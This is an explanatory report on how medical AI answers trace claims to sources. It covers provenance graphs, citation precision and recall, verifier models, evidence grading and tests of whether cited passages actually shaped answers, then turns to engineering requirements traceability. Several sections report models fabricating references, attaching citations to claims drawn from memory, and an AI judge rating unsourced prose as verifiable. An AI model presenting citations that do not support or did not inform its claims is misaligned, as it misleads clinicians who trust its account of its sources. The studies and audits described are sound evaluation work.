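The team's own system, HEG-TKG, writes its answers from a graph of facts. The lead researcher extracted the first 101 facts from curated references, such as the genetics handbook GeneReviews. Two language models then extracted more from PubMed abstracts, and each fact had to come with a quotation. The system labels a fact gold if it comes from a curated reference, silver if two models or two papers agree on it, and bronze if it rests on one model and one paper. Of the 6,316 facts, 5,456 are bronze.

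The system discards any extracted fact that conflicts with a curated one. This protects established knowledge from extraction errors, but it would also discard a new trial result that overturns an outdated handbook entry.

For the main comparison, GPT-4.1 answered all 36 scenarios three times: from memory, with retrieved passages and with facts from the graph. The team scored each answer with the Evidence Traceability Score:

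ETS = claims with a verifiable PMID / all claims in the answer

The graph answers averaged 0.372, so about 37% of their claims carried a PMID, while the other two sets scored zero. All three covered a similar share of the clinical points on the team's checklist, at 72% for the graph, 69% for retrieval and 74% for memory. All 203 citations in the graph answers led to real papers in the right field, as expected, since the model copied the PMIDs from a graph built from PubMed searches on those diseases.

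The study is named after a second measure, the Provenance Gap:

Provenance Gap = coverage − (ETS × r), or zero if the result is negative

Here coverage is the share of checklist points in the answer, and r is a reliability factor that the team set at 0.97 for the graph. A lower gap is better. The graph averaged 0.366, compared with 0.688 for retrieval and 0.743 for memory. But an answer can score better by leaving things out. One graph answer on muscular dystrophy covered only 38% of the checklist and had an ETS of 0.45, which gave it the best possible gap, zero. Another covered the whole checklist with an ETS of 0.20 and had a gap of 0.80. Retrieval scored better than memory only because its answers covered fewer points. The ETS and coverage are more informative when read separately.

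### Does traceability need a graph?

Ahmed and colleagues' experiment cannot establish their conclusion that traceability requires graph structure and not just access to documents. They base this conclusion on retrieval's score of zero, but retrieval had almost no chance of scoring higher because the ETS counts only PMIDs and the retrieved passages contained none. The retrieval prompt also asked the model only to name sources where possible, as in "per GeneReviews", whereas the graph prompt supplied PMIDs and told the model to preserve them.

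The two sets of answers also drew on different amounts of evidence. Retrieval supplied ten passages of 500 characters each, using settings the team says it did not tune, while the graph supplied facts from an average of 199 papers per scenario. A fair test would put a PMID on every passage, give both systems the same citation instruction and supply similar amounts of evidence. The study does support a simpler rule, that developers should keep the identifier attached to the evidence all the way into the model's input.

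The team also says the graph answers are 100% verifiable, including the 63% of claims without a PMID, because the system stores all the facts it supplied for each question. But the team's prompt allowed the model to go beyond those facts, saying it "MAY -- and SHOULD" add its own clinical expertise. By the team's automated count, the graph contained 60% of the checklist points and the answers covered 72%, so some of the content probably came from the model's training. For a claim without a PMID, the stored facts show what the model had available, much as a retrieval log does.

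### Do the cited papers support the claims?

The team sampled 200 claims from the graph answers and had GPT-4.1 compare each with the abstract of the cited paper. The abstract stated or implied the claim in 106 cases (53%), did not address it directly in 92 (46%) and contradicted it in two (1%). The 99% "claim-support agreement" in the study's summary is the share of claims that the abstract did not contradict. One of the two contradicted claims was about how quickly Guillain-Barré syndrome reaches its worst point, but it cited a review of CIDP. The other gave the share of patients with a certain antibody as about 6%, while the abstract gave 4.2%.

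The 46% is hard to interpret. Abstracts of guidelines often list topics without giving the advice, so the full paper may support the claim. But this group also includes bad citations, such as a gold-labelled paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye cited for a claim about recovery from Guillain-Barré syndrome. A neurologist had separately noticed this error. The paper had passed the earlier check for the right field, which shows how loose that check was. None of the seven gold citations in the sample had an abstract that directly supported the claim, while 67% of the bronze ones did. The gold sample is tiny and mostly cites one guideline, but a clinician should not take the label to mean that someone has checked the sentence against the source.

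GPT-4.1 also wrote the answers it was judging, so the result needs confirmation from people reading full papers. The team did not run this audit on the retrieval or memory answers, so the result applies only to the graph system.

### What the neurologists saw

Three neurologists at one hospital compared graph answers with memory-only answers, rating each from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced it. All three rated the graph answers higher for verifiability, by 1.65, 0.67 and 1.30 points. The smallest difference came from a trainee, who marked the graph answers down for citing facts that specialists know by heart. Ratings of how safe the answers would be for a non-specialist to use did not differ significantly, and the two senior neurologists showed almost no agreement on that question.

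The neurologists could see whether an answer had citations, so these ratings mainly confirm that PMIDs make an answer seem easier to check. A panel of three language models also rated all the answers. Without access to PubMed, the panel gave the memory answers 4.34 out of 5 for verifiability, although those answers contained no PMIDs. The score fell to 1.38 once the panel had a report on each answer's citations. The size of that drop means little, because the prompt in that round included an instruction to give low scores to answers without PMIDs. But the first round shows that a language model can rate confident prose as well sourced when it isn't.

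A typical memory answer contains 28 claims, which would take about 70 minutes to verify by hand. The team estimates that its system would cut this by 50–64%, to between 25 and 35 minutes, which is still longer than the 15-minute consultation it uses as a comparison.

### Planting errors in the evidence

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of wrong evidence by putting 15 false statements into the material supplied to the model. The model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases, mixed the true and false versions in one, and repeated the error in two. One of the repeated errors was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard care, and the other reversed the treatment of Guillain-Barré syndrome. With only 15 cases, the true rate of correct answers when the model is given false statements could be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

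The team treats this resistance as a safety net, and it is one when the statements given to the model are false. But it also means the model often did not follow the evidence it received. If a new guideline correctly reversed an old recommendation, the model could still give the outdated advice and cite the new guideline for it. A hospital that wants answers to follow its documents should therefore test the model with true updates as well as errors.

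The study also reports that all 15 errors were detectable through their citations, meaning that a reader could have found each one by following a link. However, no clinician tried to detect them, and the result is less reassuring given how long checking takes.

### A rule that drops recommendations without a source

*Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that requires every recommendation to trace to at least one extracted claim and every claim to trace to at least one publication. SCEPTER excludes any recommendation that lacks either link.

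A clinician types a description of a case into SCEPTER. A language model proposes three hypotheses and writes PubMed searches for each, and the system ranks and filters the results. The model then extracts claims from the abstracts and scores how well each fits the patient and how sound its method is. SCEPTER multiplies the method score by a weight for the type of study, from 1.00 for a meta-analysis and 0.90 for a randomised trial down to 0.25 for expert opinion. It keeps a claim as primary evidence unless another claim is at least as good on fit, method and the amount of literature behind its hypothesis, and better on at least one of them. In 150 cases from university counselling, searches found an average of 576 papers, which SCEPTER reduced to 53 papers, 7 selected claims and 3 recommendations.

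The rule catches advice that the model has added from its training without a source. It cannot catch a claim that misstates its abstract, because the claim is still linked to a publication. It also doesn't check whether the claim justifies the recommendation, whether the study's participants resemble the patient, or whether the search missed a relevant study.

A less obvious problem is that merging duplicates could hide contradictions. SCEPTER merges two claims if their wording is at least 80% similar, lists both papers as sources, and looks for contradictions only among claims that are less alike. "Caffeine increases anxiety in university students with insomnia" and "Caffeine decreases anxiety in university students with insomnia" differ by one word, so the system could merge them and count the opposing paper as support while still satisfying the rule.

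Five psychologists rated the recommendations between 4.5 and 5.0 out of 5 on every question, including 4.9 for whether the evidence justified them. Bâra and Oprea do not report comparing the extracted claims with the abstracts, which would be a better test of whether the links can be trusted.

### Grading evidence with GRADE

SCEPTER labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it. GRADE ratings depend on more than the number of trials. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) describes GRADE as the most widely adopted tool for grading the quality of evidence. For each outcome, such as death or pain, reviewers judge all the studies together and rate their certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have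 a high risk of bias, disagree with one another, involve different patients or treatments from those in question, give imprecise results or seem to be missing unpublished findings. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large.

Suppose three randomised trials find that a drug relieves pain. If the participants knew who was taking it, reviewers might lower the certainty of the evidence from high to moderate. If the participants were also all under 40 and the question concerns people over 70, reviewers might lower it again, to low.

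The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* distinguishes the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel decides the strength by weighing that certainty along with benefits, harms, costs and what patients value. It may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the disease is deadly and nothing else works.

This takes a great deal of human labour. A post by the GRADE Working Group (2026) describes a review team that spent an average of 358 minutes per study on risk of bias alone. At that rate, five trials would take about 30 hours.

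### What is known about EvidenceGrade

OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade, launched on 10 July 2026, does this kind of appraisal automatically while the clinician waits. OpenEvidence's *New feature why was this source cited* explains the service's earlier labels, which marked sources as highly relevant, new or from a top journal. None of these labels measures the strength of the evidence. Top journals also publish small studies, for example.

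Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* explains how the grading works, according to OpenEvidence's chief executive. The system checks whether a question is suitable for grading, scores the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance, and combines the results into a letter grade. An A means the evidence comes from the best achievable study designs for the question, and a B means it comes from suitable studies with notable limitations. A C means it comes from weaker designs, such as expert opinion, or from stronger ones with serious flaws. A D means it comes from case reports, laboratory work or reasoning from mechanisms, and a U means the system could not assign a grade.

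An A differs from a "high" rating in GRADE. It can rest on well-conducted observational studies, which GRADE normally starts at low, or on a current guideline with a strong recommendation, which may itself rest on low-certainty evidence. The letter also covers a whole answer, whereas GRADE would rate a drug's effect on pain separately from its effect on bleeding.

In its announcement, OpenEvidence (2026) calls EvidenceGrade a starting point but gives no accuracy figures. *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE*, a blog post by the competitor iatroX, reports that OpenEvidence has also called it a "first attempt" and argues that it approximates GRADE without fully complying with it. No independent test of the grades appears to be public.

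Researchers have tested the product's answers, with conflicting results. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* describes a June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, which found that general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could outperform OpenEvidence on several medical benchmarks. OpenEvidence objected that the researchers had a conflict of interest and had given too little attention to data contamination, meaning test material that models had already seen in training. Days later, it approached a researcher for a new study, in which physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on every measure. According to the news outlet STAT, the company supplied the data, paid the physicians and helped plan the data collection, and did not disclose its role. Neither study shows whether the evidence OpenEvidence grades as an A deserves that grade.

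To find out, testers could compare the letter grades with ratings by trained GRADE reviewers. iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* sensibly suggests measuring agreement for each outcome and type of question, and checking the A and D grades in particular. The testers would need reviews that the system has not had access to. OpenEvidence already shows clinicians reviews from Cochrane, a network that publishes GRADE ratings, so the system could match the experts on those questions by finding their published ratings.

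A good answer can also rest on weak evidence. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) describes a medical question service that scores the evidence and the answer separately. When asked whether 10% salicylic acid in soft paraffin is the same as petroleum jelly, the service found almost no direct evidence and scored the evidence 1. The answer scored 3 because it correctly explained the chemical difference and stated that direct comparisons were lacking.

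### What to store with each claim

Whichever design a developer chooses, the system should save an evidence record for each claim when it produces the answer. For the liver advice discussed earlier, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry for "This patient needs a second liver test" | Error it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Document version | American Gastroenterological Association pathway, March 2026 revision | Advice from the 2021 version |
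| Passage | The exact sentence that sets the threshold, with its location | A real source that does not support the claim |
| Population | People with type 2 diabetes; people with overweight or obesity and another metabolic risk factor; people with liver fat on a scan or raised liver enzymes | Advice applied to the wrong patient |
| Threshold | FIB-4 of 1.3 or more, or 2 or more from age 65 | A cutoff for another age group or an older edition |
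| Strength | The pathway's own grade for this advice and the name of the scale, or "none given" | A grade borrowed from another guideline |

A title and date may not identify a version, because publishers sometimes correct a document without changing either. Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency-First Medical Language Models*, identify versions of datasets and models by storing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. A hospital can do the same for its guidelines and use the codes to find the answers it has to re-audit after a revision.

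The passage should be a copy of the original text, because a model's summary could contain the mistake the clinician is trying to find. The record should also state whether the passage was in the model's input or a program attached it afterwards.

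## Checking that the cited sources support the claims

An evidence record shows which passage is supposed to support a claim, but a person or program still has to check whether it does. A hospital might check every claim in an answer before anyone acts on it, or check a sample of answers to find out how far it can trust the system.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims. "The drug lowers blood pressure and rarely causes a cough" contains two, and a source may support only one of them.
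2. Resolve each reference. Find the document it names and confirm that the details match.
3. Fetch the text and save a copy.
4. Judge support. Compare the claim with the text and record whether the text supports it, partly supports it, contradicts it or does not address it.
5. Send doubtful cases to an expert. These include contradictions, partial support, sources that nobody could open and any claim that could seriously harm a patient if it were wrong.

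Each claim has to make sense on its own before it can be checked against a source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a citation follows the single word "tallest" in a sentence about penguins. A checker first has to write out the full claim, that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Language models do this step well. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 extracted 330 claims from 72 medical answers. A doctor confirmed that all 330 were in the answers and found only six others that GPT-4 had missed.

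When resolving a reference, the program should compare the authors, journal and year as well as the title. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on stem-cell research, and the titles that ChatGPT fabricated were shortened or altered versions of real ones. A search that accepts the closest title would match such a fabrication to a genuine paper.

The saved copy matters most for web pages, which change. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, two reviewers judged web sources by what the pages contained on the day of the review. If a publisher had edited a page since ChatGPT cited it, the reviewers could have marked a good citation as bad. Their grading rule is still sensible to copy, and it counts a source as partial support if it supports only the broader topic or only some of the claims attached to it.

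### Citation precision and recall

Two scores summarise the results for an answer:

Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Citation recall = claims with at least one supporting citation / all claims

Suppose an AI system gives this advice about the 60-year-old with a liver score of 2.37:

| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The score is above the threshold for a second test | 2 | 2 |
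| The second test is usually elastography | 1 | 1 |
| A stiffness of 8 kilopascals or more calls for a specialist | 1 | 1 |
| This patient has advanced fibrosis | 1 | 0 |
| The score is inaccurate in people under 35 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 80%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. If the developer deleted the bad citation, precision would rise to 100%, but the unsupported diagnosis would remain in the answer and recall would stay at 60%. Unlike the traceability score in the Provenance Gap study, recall gives no credit for a citation that fails to support its claim.

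Neither score accounts for how important a claim is. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer cites three passages for the novel's title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know. A tester should therefore report the scores separately for claims that could change a decision.

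### SourceCheckup

Wu, Wu and colleagues published the best-known measurement for medical answers in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Their program, SourceCheckup, runs the procedure without a human. According to the 2024 preprint, GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, such as a Mayo Clinic fact sheet or a post on a Reddit medical forum. The model under test answers and lists its sources. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, a program downloads the sources, and GPT-4 compares every claim with every source. The test is fairly lenient because a claim passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the citation beside it is wrong.

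The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one claim that the cited sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search still left about 30% of its claims unsupported, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such claim.

These two figures suggest that unsupported claims tend to occur in the same answers. The answers that the doctor checked for the preprint had about five claims each. If each claim independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, about 17% of five-claim answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but more than half of GPT-4o's were. A checker who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

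GPT-4 did the judging, so the results depend on whether doctors would agree with it. For the preprint, three doctors judged 284 pairs, and GPT-4 matched their majority view 88.0% of the time. On average, any two doctors agreed with each other less often than that, but a majority view is steadier than a single doctor's and so easier to match. A 12% disagreement rate matters when judging any one claim, but it probably can't account for all of a 30% failure rate.

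All of these models have since been replaced, so the percentages are a record of how models performed at the time.

### Newer measurements

An audit in *BMJ Open* was published in April 2026 but tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions to each chatbot and classed half of the 250 answers as problematic. An answer was problematic if a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. The abstract of the audit paper, *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), gives a median completeness score of 40% for the references. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

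The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that this limits what the audit reveals about routine use. The 40% figure also can't be compared with SourceCheckup's results, because a complete reference can still fail to support the claim.

Two tests of later models produced conflicting results on how often they fabricate references. *Trust, truth and transparency* examined surgical information from nine models and reports that five fabricated no references, including ChatGPT-5 Think, Grok 4 and two Perplexity products. The older Grok 3 fabricated 34% of its references. But *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports fabrication rates of 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so newer models evidently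 can still fabricate references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Web search may explain some of the difference between the tests. In the SourceCheckup preprint, the one model that searched the web did not invent web addresses, while only 40% to 70% of the addresses from the other four worked.

Tools built for searching academic papers did better in an older test. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, from 2024, requested 100 references from each tool and checked seven details of each reference, such as its title, date and relevance to the question. SciSpace got 629 of the 700 details right and Elicit got 597 right, while ChatGPT got 592 wrong. The most common failure across the tools was relevance, with 61.6% of references not relevant to the question. Of the seven details, relevance is the closest to whether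 a source supports a claim.

### A small model that checks claims

Running a large commercial model on every claim is expensive. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, trained a verifier with only three billion parameters to do the same job. It takes a claim and a paper's title and abstract, then produces an explanation and a score from −2 (the paper clearly refutes the claim) to +2 (clearly supports it). A score of 0 means the abstract is inconclusive.

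To make training data, the team took a million PubMed articles and had a language model write two claims from each, one the article might support and one it might refute. A search paired each claim with ten similar papers. For the claims that drew mixed scores, three language models judged each pair, and the team kept a pair if two of them agreed exactly and the third was within one point. This left about 1.5 million examples. In a sample of 100, the resulting scores exactly matched the consensus of three human annotators 74 times. The annotators' own first scores matched that consensus 54, 57 and 69 times.

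The two versions of Med-V1 chose correctly between "supports", "contradicts" and "not enough information" about 73% of the time on 14,274 test pairs from five collections. GPT-5 and other large models scored between 72% and 74%, and the same small models without Med-V1's training scored about 51%. Part of the shortfall comes from flaws in the tests. Two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's apparent mistakes and judged that in 139, either its answer was acceptable or the claim was too badly written to check.

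### How the citation format changes the result

Jin and colleagues then put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5, asking for citations in seven formats. A program matched the citations to PubMed records, and Med-V1 scored each claim against the matched abstract. The team treated a citation with no match as fabricated, and a claim that scored 0 or less as unsupported.

| Format | Citations that matched a record | Matched citations that did not support the claim |
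|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver, common in medicine | 61–83% | 43–56% across these and the next row |
| APA or MLA, common in other fields | 45–50% | See above |
| PubMed number (PMID) only | 100% | 96% for GPT-4o, 86% for GPT-5 |
| DOI, a publisher's identifier, only | Very few | Over 80% for GPT-4o, 48% for GPT-5 |

The row for PMIDs shows the same pattern that Ahmed and colleagues found with other models. The numbers led to real papers, but these rarely supported the claims. For example, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging for keyhole surgery to support a claim about skin moisturisers. Unlike names, titles and journals, a PMID alone does not tie a citation to a subject.

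The program accepted PubMed's top match for each written-out reference, so it may have paired some fabricated references with real papers. It also counted genuine books and reports as fabricated if PubMed had no record of them.

GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer and GPT-4o made 5 to 7, but the share that failed the check was similar in most formats. Longer answers therefore contained more supported claims and more unsupported ones. GPT-5 averaged at most 8.3 supported claims per answer, while human experts averaged 10.3 claims, supported or not. The comparison therefore favours the humans unless sources supported all their claims.

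### A human baseline

An AI's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate to compare it with. Fabricated references are rare in published papers, at about one in 24,000 in the audit that CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes. However, a human author can easily misread a genuine paper.

Jin and colleagues looked for such misreadings in 6,152 clinical guidelines from 2015 to 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each had a single citation and ran Med-V1 on them. Med-V1 rated 54.2% of the statements as supported by the cited paper and about 5% as contradicted, roughly 1,600 partially and 1,100 strongly. Two annotators reviewed 50 partial and 50 strong contradictions and confirmed 32 of the 100 as misattributions. The other 68 were flagged because of badly worded claims, abstracts with too little detail, model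 errors and other causes.

Seventeen of the 32 concerned whether a treatment works. In one, a guideline states that exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial was a small pilot that found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. The statement could still be true, but this trial is not evidence for it.

If the sample is representative, about 700 to 1,000 of the 57,000 statements (1.2% to 1.8%) cite a paper that contradicts them. The range reflects how the 32 might divide between partial and strong contradictions. The true figure could be higher, since nobody reviewed the statements that Med-V1 did not flag.

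This 1% or 2% counts only contradictions, whereas the 43–56% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 also counts every claim that the abstract didn't settle, so the two figures can't be compared directly. By the rule that the team applied to the AI answers, 45.8% of the guideline statements would also count as unsupported, which is within the AI range. Many guideline authors presumably relied on details in the full paper that the abstract leaves out. A score of 0 can thus mean either a good citation whose evidence is in the full paper or a paper on the wrong subject, and readers have to open the paper to tell which. The clearer difference is that between 17% and 55% of the AI citations in the written-out formats matched no paper at all.

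### Triage: deciding which claims an expert reads

A verifier with these weaknesses can still save an expert most of the reading. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Its verifier catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Supported | 90 | 810 | 900 |
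| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The expert reads the 180 flagged claims and finds that half are unsupported. At two and a half minutes per claim, the rate implied by Ahmed and colleagues' estimate for checking an answer by hand, this takes seven and a half hours, whereas checking every claim would take almost 42. Ten unsupported claims were not flagged. They make up 1.2% of the unflagged claims, compared with the 10% of all claims that were unsupported at the start.

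The share of a verifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same verifier would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 supported claims, so 16% of its flags would be correct. This is one reason why 32 correct flags out of 100 is a respectable result for the guideline audit, where contradictions were rare. It is also why a hospital can't judge a verifier by its share of correct flags alone.

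The 90% and 10% are assumptions, so a hospital needs to measure its own figures by having an expert check the flagged claims and a random sample of unflagged ones. Among 300 unflagged claims in the first example, the expert should expect to find about four unsupported claims. If the sample contains many more, the verifier is missing more than the hospital assumed. Claims about doses and treatments can go to the expert regardless of the verifier's score.

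### What a passed check leaves open

A verifier that reads only the abstract may flag a claim whose evidence is in the full paper, or pass one that the abstract states more boldly than the results justify. The practical remedy is to fetch the full text before an expert reviews a flagged claim, and for any claim that matters a great deal, flagged or not. Med-V1's developers trained and tested it mainly on titles and abstracts, so its accuracy on full papers is an open question.

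A worse problem is that a judge that can't look up references may accept fabricated ones, much as the language models in the Provenance Gap study rated answers without PMIDs as highly verifiable. SourceCheckup and Med-V1 avoid this by giving the judge the fetched text. Anyone who asks a chatbot whether its own references are correct should make sure it opens them.

A cited source can also support a claim and still be weak evidence. Jin and colleagues note that Med-V1 does not assess study design, risk of bias or whether the findings apply to other people. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scores each claim on both whether the cited page supports it and whether the page is credible. This separates claims backed by credible pages from those that repeat an unreliable site.

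### Testing whether the source shaped the answer

None of these checks tests attribution faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from its training and then attaches a passage that agrees. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may give the same answer and cite the same passage naming Berlin whether or not it used the passage. Testers therefore have to change the input and see whether the output changes.

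The simplest change is to remove the source. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) counts a citation as causal only if the output changes when the cited passage is removed. This test can miss real influence. If two passages give the same threshold, the model may use both, and removing one will make no difference.

Another method is to add short phrases that a model has cited to other passages, ask the question again and see whether the model cites the altered passages. Wallat and colleagues tried this with Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, on questions from a public dataset. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

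Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. Planting words in passages that the model had already cited elsewhere did not increase citations to them. The model cited these passages 100% of the time without the planted words and 79% to 90% of the time with them. Planting did lead the model to cite relevant passages it had not cited before, for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a web-based one. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

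Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents were no more faithful, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure for current systems in general. Both claims read too much into the result. The 57% is how often one model followed planted words, which is evidence that it chose citations partly by matching text but doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Joker case, the model could have taken the name from the Ledger article and then attached the wrong label.

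Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The study tested only one small model on one-fact questions, but it suggests that citing and answering can be partly separate processes.

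### Altering a fact in the source

A tester can find out where an answer came from by changing the fact itself, as in the earlier test that moved the liver threshold from 1.3 to 2.5. In November, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this at scale in *Cited but Unused*, replacing a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original number, it had used its memory.

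Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. For the seven-billion-parameter version, it also rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved the date by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century, so the model was more likely to ignore an implausible source. The researchers did not test the much larger models behind commercial products.

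In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. More usefully, in about a quarter of cases the largest Qwen model reported both the number in the passage and the number from memory, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. A clinician would want a system to do this when a guideline conflicts with its training.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims the model had made from memory without altering anything. Standard support checkers did no better than chance, and removing passages did only slightly better. The best method compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at most 45% of the claims it flagged were actually from memory, and it needs internal probabilities that most commercial models do not expose.

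Support checking apparently failed because the small language models used as checkers overlooked a changed number. The researchers argue instead that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That explains ordinary use well, where such a citation would rightly pass, but it can't explain this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained its number, yet the checker rated those claims as slightly better supported than the rest. For doses, dates and thresholds, a program should therefore compare the figures directly.

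### When faithfulness matters if the claim is supported anyway

Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim that did not come from it. But a reader with a single answer is no worse off as long as the passage supports the claim, just as a doctor does nothing wrong by remembering a threshold and then looking it up.

Faithfulness matters when someone draws a conclusion about the system from its citations. A hospital that checks 200 answers and finds them all supported may conclude that the system follows the hospital's documents. If the model produced the answers from its training, the check shows only that its training and the documents agreed at the time. That agreement can end when a guideline is updated, and it may never have covered local rules, such as the hospital's own choice of antibiotic. An investigator who traces a harmful answer to the cited document could correct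 the document and find that the answer stays the same.

The alteration test is most useful on facts that the model can state without the documents. When the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the number without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not. In a hospital, these facts include long-standing doses and thresholds, which clinicians would also be least likely to look up after a revision. A tester can alter each of them in a copy of the document collection, ask the relevant questions and list the answers that do not change.

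## Tracing engineering designs to requirements, codes and calculations

An AI system can misread a requirement and then calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. Redoing the calculation does not test those inputs, so engineers also need to trace each design to its requirements.

### Links in both directions

Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, define requirements traceability as the ability to follow a requirement both forward and backward through a project. Going forward, every requirement leads to a part of the design that meets it and to a test or calculation that confirms this. Going backward, every part of the design leads to a requirement that explains why it is there. Engineers often record the links in a table called a traceability matrix. A matrix for a floor beam resting on two supports could look like this, with loads in kilonewtons (kN):

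| Requirement | Design element | Test or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Carry 10 kN per metre over a 6 m span without breaking | Beam section and steel grade | Bending moment of 45 kN·m against the section's resistance |
| Sag by no more than span/250, which is 24 mm | Stiffness of the beam section | Calculated deflection against 24 mm |
| Support both ends of the beam | Two bearing plates | Load of 30 kN on each plate against its resistance |

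An empty cell in the last column means nobody has confirmed the requirement. If the drawings include a bracket that appears in no row, the bracket is either unnecessary or serves a requirement that nobody wrote down. The matrix also shows what to redo after a change. If the client raises the load, the engineer has to repeat all three calculations.

### How aviation uses the links

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on civil aircraft. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have, from Level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to Level E, which has no objectives. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises the guidance in *AC 20-115D* (2017), which tells manufacturers to satisfy every objective for their software's level and produce records showing that they have done so.

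*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the chain at Level A, which runs from system requirements through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code, with links to test cases. Suppose an aircraft must warn the crew when 30 minutes of fuel remain. A high-level software requirement might be to calculate the remaining time every second from the fuel quantity and flow. Low-level requirements would give the formula and the response to a failed sensor, and each would lead to lines of code. A reviewer working backward asks which requirement each piece of code serves, and may find functions that nobody asked for.

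A link between two requirements does not prove that the lower-level one complies with the higher-level one. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) therefore has separate entries in its project table for whether high-level requirements are traceable to system requirements and whether they comply with them. Similarly, checking that a citation exists is different from checking that it supports the claim.

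DO-330 is the companion document on software tools. A tool needs qualification if a team relies on its output without verifying it, much as in EASA's principle for AI tools. DO-330 has three criteria for deciding how much proof a tool needs:

- Criterion 1 covers tools that could put an error into the software, such as a program that generates flight code.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could only miss an error, but whose results the team also uses to justify doing less checking elsewhere.
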